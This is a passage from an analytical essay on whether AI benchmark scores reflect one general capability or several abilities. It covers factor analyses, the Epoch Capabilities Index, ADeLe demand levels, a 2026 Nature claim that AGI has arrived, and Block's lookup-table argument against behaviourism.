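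He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another. His evidence is that after he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing it produces negative correlations by arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must then add up to about zero, so if one is above zero, others must be below it. Even if they had no other connection, they would correlate at −1/4, so the average of −0.24 is no evidence of trade-offs.

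Some pairs do stand out after the removal, with MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. Difficulty may be a simpler explanation. GSM8K and MATH both consist of maths problems, but GSM8K, the easier set, correlated with the easier programming test, while MATH correlated with the hard science questions.

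### Separating size from ability

Kearns addresses the problem by controlling for model size, which developers of downloadable models publish. He predicted each of 19 task scores from size alone, then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 for the raw scores and 0.48 for the errors. So size explains part of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on many others.

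His next step was to build size into the factor analysis itself. In his *structured capabilities model*, size affects the abilities behind the scores:

ability = *w* log(size) + remainder.

The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in an ability, and *w* can be different for each ability.

He also changed the scale of the scores. If *c* is the score that guessing would give, a score *B* becomes

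log[(*B* − *c*)/(1 − *B*)].

This stretches the scale near the top. On a task with two possible answers, where *c* is 0.5, going from 98 to 99 per cent counts about nine times as much as going from 75 to 76.

| Analysis | Largest factors' shares of the common variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scores, without size | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaled scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

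The table does not support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion that disappears once the analysis includes size. The factor had already split when he changed the scale, and adding size made almost no further difference. The split also does not mean that the abilities are independent. His method allows the factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities.

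The first factor covers simple tasks such as counting objects, which fairly small models can do. The second covers sarcasm and judgments about causes, and it rises in larger models. The third, which includes keeping track of objects as people swap them, appears mostly in the largest models. The factors could reflect three different abilities, or they could reflect easy, medium and hard tasks that all draw on the same ability, as with Krakauer's pairs.

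The thesis also tests whether the new abilities predict scores better. For each task, Kearns used the lower-scoring 80 per cent of models to predict the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 with his abilities, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with size alone. The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it comes from one task. But size alone did far worse than either, so a model's other scores clearly contain information about its abilities that its size does not.

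Separating size from ability helps clarify what benchmark scores measure. Testers can then check whether a model does better than others of its size, which might reveal an advance in training methods.

If greater size gives a model more general ability, though, subtracting the effect of size removes part of what a realist wants to measure. Similarly, practice makes athletes fitter, so subtracting its effect from their results would also subtract much of their fitness. Kearns says his model cannot establish what causes what.

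### A deep world and a contingent one

Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce the same table of scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers have to work on each one separately. They do so because customers want models that can do many things.

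The program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict the next word of text from the web overtook specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks.

The example of the five skills shows why scores cannot settle the question. The shared part could be general ability, as in a deep world, or money spent on every skill, as in a contingent one, and the variances, correlations and components would be exactly the same. Testing more models on more benchmarks would give a more precise estimate of the shared part without showing what it is.

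Models score high on the "Claudiness" component if they are good at *agentic* tasks, which require acting over many steps (such as operating a computer), but relatively bad at video and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, and the bottom five are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch AI connects this with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The pattern is weak evidence that raising one ability does not improve everything equally, because if it did, the same focus should also have made Claude exceptional at maths.

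That counts only slightly against a strictly deep world, because the component is borderline statistically significant and a world with a strong common ability could still leave developers some room to specialise. Epoch AI calls it a bit of evidence for the contingent view and thinks that spending patterns may be better evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if every skill improved along with the others. But they might also do this because training on one industry's work improves models more widely.

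The two worlds also lead to different forecasts. In a deep world, progress on any demanding task should carry over to others. In a contingent world, models can still improve at almost everything, but only as long as developers can pay for each improvement.

### Changing one skill and watching the others

To tell the worlds apart, someone has to change one thing and see what else changes. Suppose that a developer trains a model on algebra alone until its algebra score rises by 10 points. Here are three possible results for the four tasks in the invented benchmark table:

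| | Algebra | Translation | Programming | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common ability | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Overlapping abilities | +10 | +1 | +6 | +2 |
| Separate abilities | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thomson's theory of bonds predicts the middle row, since algebra probably has more in common with programming than with translation. The experiment is much easier with machines than with people, because a developer can copy a model, train one copy and keep the other for comparison.

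In such an experiment, algebra training might also teach a model to check its work or to write answers in the required form, which would raise other scores without improving its general ability. To control for this, the experimenter could train another copy for just as long on very easy questions in the same format. Training can also damage existing skills. If algebra improved while translation got worse, neither the deep nor the contingent world, in its simple form, would explain the result.

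Burnell and colleagues have similar evidence, although they did not train any models. Some of their 29 models had been given *instruction tuning*, extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. If it caused both differences, it improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, which a single ability cannot explain. But the tuned models may have differed from the rest in other ways. The language-modelling tests also reward a model for continuing ordinary text, which instruction tuning trains it not to do, so the lower scores may reflect a change in how the models respond more than a loss of ability.

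Kearns suggests altering the circuits inside a model that are connected with one capability and measuring what happens to the others. In a deep world, damaging the circuits behind algebra should also lower translation scores.

Epoch AI proposes a test that requires no access to the model's training or internals. The tester finds a benchmark that measures something unusual, makes sure its questions have not leaked into the training data, and checks whether the results follow the general factor. In a contingent world they should not, because nobody will have paid to improve that skill. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual when developers do not publish what they train on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than others, so a search for unusual tests may mainly find those that make models look uneven.

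Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test when they adapted three psychological tests for language models. In one, the model completes a grid of patterns; in another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking twice in the same place; and in the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks.

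This is evidence for a shared factor, since few customers need a model that sorts cards. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.97. The models also differed in age and cost, so the earlier confound applies. Psychologists have also written about these tests for decades, although the researchers generated many of the questions by computer.

The pattern grids in picture form, by contrast, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, for which only six models had scores. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation with the standard average, but the low figure fits other results in the study. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a version of the box search that used only pictures, and 0.99 when it got the same information in words as well. The people who took the box search did about equally well with words and pictures.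 So for these models, reading a picture seems to be partly a separate skill, which a high general score does not guarantee.

An evaluator who has only a table of scores can predict that a model with a high general score will probably summarise contracts well. Companies want models that can do this, so the model will probably have either general ability or specific training on contracts. The evaluator can be less sure that the model can correct a knitting pattern. In a deep world it should manage that too, but in a contingent one it may never have had the training, and the evaluator would have to test it on knitting patterns to find out.

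## One capability number or a profile of abilities: the Epoch index and ADeLe

Evaluators can test whether underlying capability explains a table of scores by hiding some of the scores and trying to predict them. Researchers have done this with two current evaluation systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability score, while ADeLe (*annotated demand levels*) gives each model a profile of 18 abilities.

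### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Like METR, they use an item response model, but they apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent. The slope α is large if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

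This is a restricted version of the realist formula in the Copenhagen paper. Intelligence becomes a single number, *C*, and an S-shaped curve turns it into a score on each benchmark. The curves differ only in position and steepness. These restrictions make the formula testable, because they imply that every benchmark ranks AI models in the same order, apart from noise.

Most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks. The paper's data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible number. Models that have taken more than one benchmark provide the links. Suppose that all slopes are 1:

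1. An old model scores 73 per cent on an easy test. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty.
2. It scores 27 per cent on a medium test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The medium test is therefore 2 units harder than the easy one.
3. A new model scores 88 per cent on the medium test. It is 2 units above the test and so 3 units above the old model.
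4. The new model scores 50 per cent on a hard test, so the test's difficulty equals the new model's capability.
5. The old model is 3 units below the hard test and should score σ(−3), or about 5 per cent, on it.

Anyone can check this prediction by giving the old model the hard test.

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and someone has to choose a scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167.

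If the Claude anchor is the June 2024 version, which scores 1.81 in the paper, one of the paper's units is worth about 24 points on the public index. Astra is therefore about 0.7 units above GPT-5. On WinoGrande, Astra should score only slightly higher than GPT-5, at 97 per cent compared with 93. On a benchmark with a slope of 4 where GPT-5 scores 50 per cent, Astra should score 94.

### How well the number predicts

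To test the model, Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86 per cent of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Part of this accuracy comes from estimating how hard each benchmark is. Within a single benchmark, the model accounted on average for 71 per cent of the variance where there were more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent where there were more than 40.

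The capability numbers also predict METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the others. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. This is good evidence that the index carries over to other tests of the same period. But benchmark scores and horizons have both risen steadily, so a model's release date would also predict its horizon fairly well.

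The statistical model's prediction errors differ by AI developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If capability were one thing and the errors were only noise, they should not vary by developer. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component reflects the same pattern.

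Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers inflate the results by optimizing for particular benchmarks. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers report their scores with ten on which they do not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the results probably don't come mainly from training for well-known tests, although a developer can train for a benchmark without announcing it.

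The index can't predict performance on a new benchmark until several models have been tested on it, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope are unknown before then. To predict how well system A will summarise contracts, an evaluator would first have to test other systems on that task.

### From "capability" to "intelligence"

Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and says that it should capture "a broad, underlying capability". On the same page, Epoch AI writes that "a little extra intelligence goes a long way" where a benchmark's curve is steep, but gives no argument for moving from capability to intelligence.

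The method does not justify it. The fit gives each model one number that reproduces the scores, and it would do this just as easily for the five invented skills that had nothing in common except that developers improved them all every year. By Chollet's definition, intelligence also depends on how much knowledge and practice a system needed to reach its level of skill, and the index contains no information on either. Ho and colleagues are more careful. They say they assume that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case", because they wanted to try the simplest version first.

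### Putting people on the scale

A single number works particularly badly for comparing models with people. Most people do well on visual puzzles that many models fail, but many models do well on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, where most people do little better than guessing. The formula makes every benchmark rank test-takers in the same order, so no choice of difficulties and slopes can put people ahead on the puzzles and models ahead on GPQA Diamond.

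Researchers who extended the index in 2026 therefore gave every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and the weighted sum replaces α*C* in the formula. The researchers included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most. In August 2026 the comparison looked like this:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
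|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance jobs | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since the best models have not taken them |

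The second row does not show that models are better scientists than people, because wide recall raises scores on these benchmarks. On one of the chemistry tests, specialists with doctorates scored only 43 per cent, while the best model scored 81.

The four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than one did. But the data contained only 6 per cent of the possible scores, and repeated runs of the analysis at first settled on two different sets of abilities. To get a single set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family usually improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence. The fourth ability may reflect only the age of the tests, because the benchmarks that define it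 best were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier. The evidence that one number is too few is therefore strong, but the evidence for these particular four abilities is much weaker.

### What a point is worth

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the index's units depends on the assumed curve, not on anything in the models. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50 to 88 per cent takes 2 units of capability, and so does raising it from 88 to 98. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the second step would take only about a quarter as much as the first.

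Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. The line predicted hidden scores just as well, accounting for 87 per cent of the variance compared with the S-curve's 86, so the scores are no reason to prefer the S-curve's units. Epoch AI's claim that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150 holds only if the curve has the right shape.

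This makes little difference to the ranking of models. Even the critic who raised the objection grants that replacing every index value with its rank would leave the overall picture much the same, since values and ranks correlate at about 0.97. It matters more for claims about the speed of progress, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If new benchmarks covered a narrower range of ability than old ones, a small improvement in the models would produce a large jump in scores. The fit can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but this assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

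Ho and colleagues estimate that the speed of progress almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's horizons also seem to have started growing faster that year, but this may not confirm the estimate, because a change in the tests could have affected both. The statistical evidence is not strong either, since Ho and colleagues' method detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

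### ADeLe: grading the questions first

ADeLe starts by describing what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 rubrics for doing this. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the capability and spread measures, is a co-author.

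Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three sample questions per level. In one puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A worksheet of ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, takes longer than one sum but has the same level for quantitative reasoning.

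OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its grades correlated at 0.86 on average with the agreed judgments of five people. The grades can also be used to check construct validity. In a later note, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with the abilities the questions demanded. The two lists had nothing in common for nine of the benchmarks. SciBench had the closest match, with two of the five abilities named on either list appearing on both. The standard is strict, because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it includes enough questions across the range of levels.

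To work out a model's ability, for example in natural science, the researchers take four steps:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level than natural science.
2. Calculate the share that the model answers correctly at each level.
3. Fit an S-curve to these shares, which gives an agent characteristic curve.
4. Read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

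For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 3,800 questions remain after the first step. The model answers 62 per cent of them correctly, and its ability is 4.3. As with Hernández-Orallo's earlier capability measure, including the hardest questions more than once would lower that percentage but not the ability.

The mix of questions still matters, as it did for that measure, because a science question may also need mathematics that the model lacks. The curves are also fitted to an artificial data point at level 20, with no successes, that carries half of the total weight. This point matters most for the strongest models, which still answer many level-5 questions correctly. Their estimated abilities are above 5, where there are no real data.

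### Predicting success on new benchmarks

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a predictor made of many decision trees, to estimate the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. Its inputs are the question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses a standard numerical code for each word, and the other is a small language model trained to make the same prediction.

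They judged the predictors by a measure called *AUROC*. Pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. These are the averages from the preprint, with more weight on the more accurate models:

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word codes | Trained language model |
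|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On known tasks, the demand levels predict no better than the trained language model, but the random forest trains in four seconds, compared with 300 hours for the language model. On new benchmarks, the demand levels predict better than the language model, while the word codes do slightly worse than guessing. The demand levels also give more accurate estimated chances, which on new benchmarks are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

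An evaluator could therefore rate the demands of a set of questions about contracts and estimate how system A will do before any system has tried them, which the Epoch index does not allow. The estimates would be least reliable for strong systems. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on known tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to gaps in the questions, including a shortage of very hard ones. They say their scales do not saturate, since anyone can add a level 6, but the set of questions can still become too easy. o1 already answered 84 per cent of them correctly, so an evaluator would probably learn little from them about GPT-6 Astra.

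The preprint dates from March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in 2026. The ADeLe Team's later figures for known and new tasks differ from the preprint's by less than 0.01. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand levels to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model responds.

### Choosing abilities in advance

The ADeLe Team fixed its list of abilities in advance because it distrusts factors extracted from a population of models. Factor analysis can find only abilities on which the models in a sample differ. If they all read English equally well, reading explains none of the differences between their scores, so the analysis finds no reading factor, even though every test depends on reading. It also finds no factor for an ability that all the models lack.

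This is less of a problem with people, whose abilities have kept much the same structure for decades. New models arrive every few months, and the team thinks this is one of the main reasons why some studies of language models found three factors and others one or two. The team criticizes the Epoch index for the same reason. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's index value may shift slightly when other models are added to the data.

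These shifts seem small enough that the index can still track progress. When Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, the estimate nearly always stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The objection is stronger against treating a factor as a list of what models can do.

Fixing the list in advance has a drawback too, because a rubric can produce a figure for an ability that does not exist. If someone graded questions by how many long words they contain, success would fall as the level rose, because questions with long words tend to be harder. Every model would then get a score for an "ability" with long words. Grading the other demands as well reduces this risk, but only if the list includes whatever makes the questions hard.

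### Whether prediction shows that the abilities are real

Both systems are realist in form, since they posit something that underlies the scores. The ADeLe researchers are more firmly realist. They treat an ability as a property of the model that helps cause its results. In their view, a model with an ability of 2 fails a question that demands 4 because its ability is too low. Microsoft's *ADeLe* likewise refers to "underlying capabilities that drive their performance". The Epoch index's website also describes an underlying capability, but its paper treats the number as a convenient simplification.

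ADeLe treats many abilities as real and needs no overall score, which a pluralist would welcome. But *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the ADeLe researchers, calls the abilities "general (universal)", and the team expects them to apply to people, animals and machines. A pluralist would doubt that a desert ant and a language model belong on the same 18 scales.

Good predictions alone do not prove that the abilities exist, because much simpler information can also predict well. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model answers 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. A predictor that uses only whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.81, the same as ADeLe's average for new tasks. ADeLe's demand levels may therefore succeed largely because they indicate how hard a question is for any model. Researchers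 could test this by using the predictor trained on one model to predict the results of another with a similar overall score. If it does just as well, the differences between the two models' profiles add little to the prediction.

The random forest learns directly from the demand levels and the model's record of successes, so it does not use the ability profile either. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the question features predict about as well as all 19, and the ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as someone builds a predictive model from it. This is convenient for an evaluator but awkward for a realist, because if several different lists predict equally well, prediction cannot show which of them names the real abilities.

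The way the abilities vary provides better evidence. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were stronger in logic and mathematics, in picking out relevant information and even in understanding other minds, although that last result comes from only about 300 questions. If size and reasoning training both acted through a single capability, each should have raised all the scores. The pattern suggests at least two factors behind the scores, but this was not a controlled experiment, because the models also differed in other ways.

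A better test would be to give one copy of a model extra training and compare it with a copy that didn't get it. ADeLe makes the prediction more exact. If training in logic raises that ability from level 3 to level 4, the trained copy should improve on questions that demand about level 3 to 5 in logic and no other ability that the model lacks. If it also improved on history questions that need almost no logic, that would favour the Epoch index's single capability.

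## Claims that general intelligence has arrived, and the lookup-table objection

Neither the Epoch index nor ADeLe includes a level at which a model counts as generally intelligent. Four professors at the University of California San Diego think language models have already passed any reasonable threshold. They made their case in *Nature* on 2 February 2026, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They answer yes in the subtitle, "The evidence is clear". Other people drew the same conclusion from ARC-AGI-3 scores seven months later.

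### From breadth of performance to general intelligence

They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They then require enough breadth (abilities in several domains, such as maths, language, science and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in each). They set no threshold because they think any exact line would be arbitrary. Instead they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

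The argument, as Johnson describes it for the university and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes it, goes roughly like this:

1. We don't look inside other people's heads to find out whether they are intelligent. We "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving".
2. We should judge machines by the same standard. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, so we can't require that of a machine. Nor does a machine have to think as people do.
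3. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. Above it are gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. At the top are revolutionary scientific discoveries.
4. The best models have reached the first two tiers, and very few people ever reach the third.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

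For the lowest tier, Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the real people.

This is an argument from breadth, but it has no task distribution or rule for combining scores, so it is hard to say what would count against the conclusion. A system may fail at some tasks and still qualify as generally intelligent, but nobody has said how many it may fail.

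Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, including these:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases too |
| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it only ever spoke to us by radio |
| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |
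| Models lack a model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked |

The answer about chess masters assumes that intelligence is skill. By Chollet's definition, the two masters differ in exactly the respect that matters.

Two of the other answers drew criticism from readers of Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the starting definition refers to what people can do, and that people can control their bodies. Chen and colleagues call demanding this of a machine anthropocentric, but their own definition is anthropocentric too. In effect they have taken a list of human tasks and removed one that the models do badly. Will Conner thought they had used the Oracle example to assert what they needed to prove. If a general intelligence has to cope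 with new situations, it may have to work out for itself what is worth doing in them, which an oracle that waits for questions never does.

### The published replies

Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* expands a short reply that he, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro had published in *Nature*. They object that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term "artificial general intelligence", which the three say originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, including the pursuit of goals without constant human help. They accept that models do well on benchmarks but doubt that this success carries over to real work.

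Some of their evidence is weak. They cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but even a capable system adds nothing to output if nobody uses it. Their claim that models struggle with long tasks is also in tension, at least for software, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks of about twelve hours.

Marcus and his co-authors take their most interesting evidence from a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news outlets. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. They conclude that similar outputs can hide different processes. That is true, but in this study the difference showed up in the answers once someone asked about confidence. The study is therefore a good reason to ask more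 questions, but it gives little reason to think that no set of answers could ever be enough.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April, Vannacci (2026) objected to treating people and models as two black boxes. He argued that we have no full explanation of human thought, but that engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

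No machine could meet that standard, because every machine's mechanism fully explains its behaviour. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text also doesn't tell us what procedures it learned in order to predict well, which someone interested in its intelligence would want to know.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that inferring thought from how a model sounds is circular. Developers design models to sound like thoughtful people, so sounding like one is no longer good evidence of thought. This is a serious objection to the Turing test, but it has less force against evidence from programming, where, as Salvaggio himself says, the code either runs or doesn't.

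Salvaggio calls the theory behind the *Nature* article "functionalism", the assumption that whatever behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Philosophers more often call this assumption "behaviourism" and use "functionalism" for theories about the causal roles of a system's internal states. After a quick look at the article, Patrick Lin wrote on Daily Nous that it seemed to depend on behaviourism, which he considered a huge liability.

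### A machine that looks up its answers

Many philosophers consider it a liability because of an argument Block made in 1981 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, he claims, even if one were fully intelligent and the other had no intelligence at all.

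Block begins by making the opposing view as strong as he can. Human judges are a weak point in Turing's test, because they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a stupid one. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's sentences around. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge, so that on the improved view a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. The word "capacity" allows for people who are paralysed or who choose to play dumb.

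The usual counterexamples to behaviourism don't work against this. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could keep up a perfect pretence of having it. Block therefore describes a machine that could:

1. Fix the length of the conversation, say an hour of typing. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour.
2. The programmers list all of them and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense.
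3. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line.
4. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but it does so only by matching text against a list. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. If he is right, the capacity to behave intelligently is not enough for intelligence, and the machine must lack something in how it produces its replies.

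Block accepts that intelligent beings may work differently from us. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to run on quite different principles. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument requires only that *some* ways of producing the right replies do not count as intelligent.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but thinks its linguistic behaviour is enough to show this. The machine is like a suitor who repeats love poetry a friend whispers to him. We give him no credit for it because he is only reciting. But we can't tell from his words that he is reciting, so Ben-Yami has to count the source of the words as part of the behaviour. Block would call that source an internal process, so the disagreement looks mostly about terminology.

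### The size of the table

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could survive. People speak at about 200 words a minute, or 1,000 characters if a word has five. English is so predictable that he counts only one bit per character, which is a low estimate. A minute of talk therefore contains 1,000 bits, and the number of different conversations doubles with every bit:

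| Length of conversation | Bits | Possible conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 83 | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10 seconds | 167 | 10<sup>50</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 10<sup>301</sup> |

A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge does half the talking, this halves the number of bits, but a minute of conversation would still need about 10<sup>150</sup> entries.

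Shieber then imagined a universe filled with storage, with one bit in each smallest physically meaningful volume. The machine would run out of replies after 36.6 seconds. In a universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, it would run out after 37.2 seconds. These times are too long, because the machine has to fetch its replies and no signal travels faster than light. Allowing for one round trip, the best possible store would have a radius of about 13 light-seconds and run out after 26.9 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would run out after 5.6 seconds.

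So anything of ordinary size that holds a long, open conversation must be compressing the table, using procedures that each cover a vast number of cases. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10<sup>20</sup> entries, but the multiplication method that children learn at school fits on a page. If a pocket device gets a random selection of these products right, we can be sure that it calculates them.

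Tim Maudlin, who raised the lookup-table objection to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, thinks the table's size is irrelevant. Block's machine only has to be conceivable, because the question is what intelligence is. Once we grant that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how small it could be remains an open question. The pocket device supports his view, since it uses a general procedure rather than a table and nobody calls it intelligent.

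Maudlin and Shieber can both be right, because they answer different questions. Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test does not logically entail intelligence, but he argues that once physics rules out the lookup table, a good conversation is strong evidence of what is going on inside the speaker.

McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, questions whether the table would be unintelligent. He rules out tables that people fill in by acting out the replies, since the intelligence would then be theirs. He asks us to allow that scientists may one day write a program that models a human mind. Another program could speed up the model by replacing its calculations, one by one, with stored results. Programmers optimise ordinary software this way without changing its behaviour. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott sees no reason to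 deny that the optimised version, which is Block's table, is intelligent too.

But many small changes can add up to a large one. Someone who looks up 7 × 8 in a printed table isn't multiplying, even if the person who made the table did. McDermott's argument shows that we can't dismiss the table out of hand, but it gives little reason to think that a table could be intelligent.

Whether Block's machine is a problem for Chen and colleagues depends on how we read them. If general intelligence is nothing more than the ability to do almost all of the tasks, then the machine (in a world with room for it) has it for every task that people can do by typing, which is hard to believe. But if behaviour is only evidence of general intelligence, as their word "infer" suggests, the machine does not refute them. They would then be realists about whatever they are inferring, and would need to explain what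 it is.

### Small tables and leaked questions

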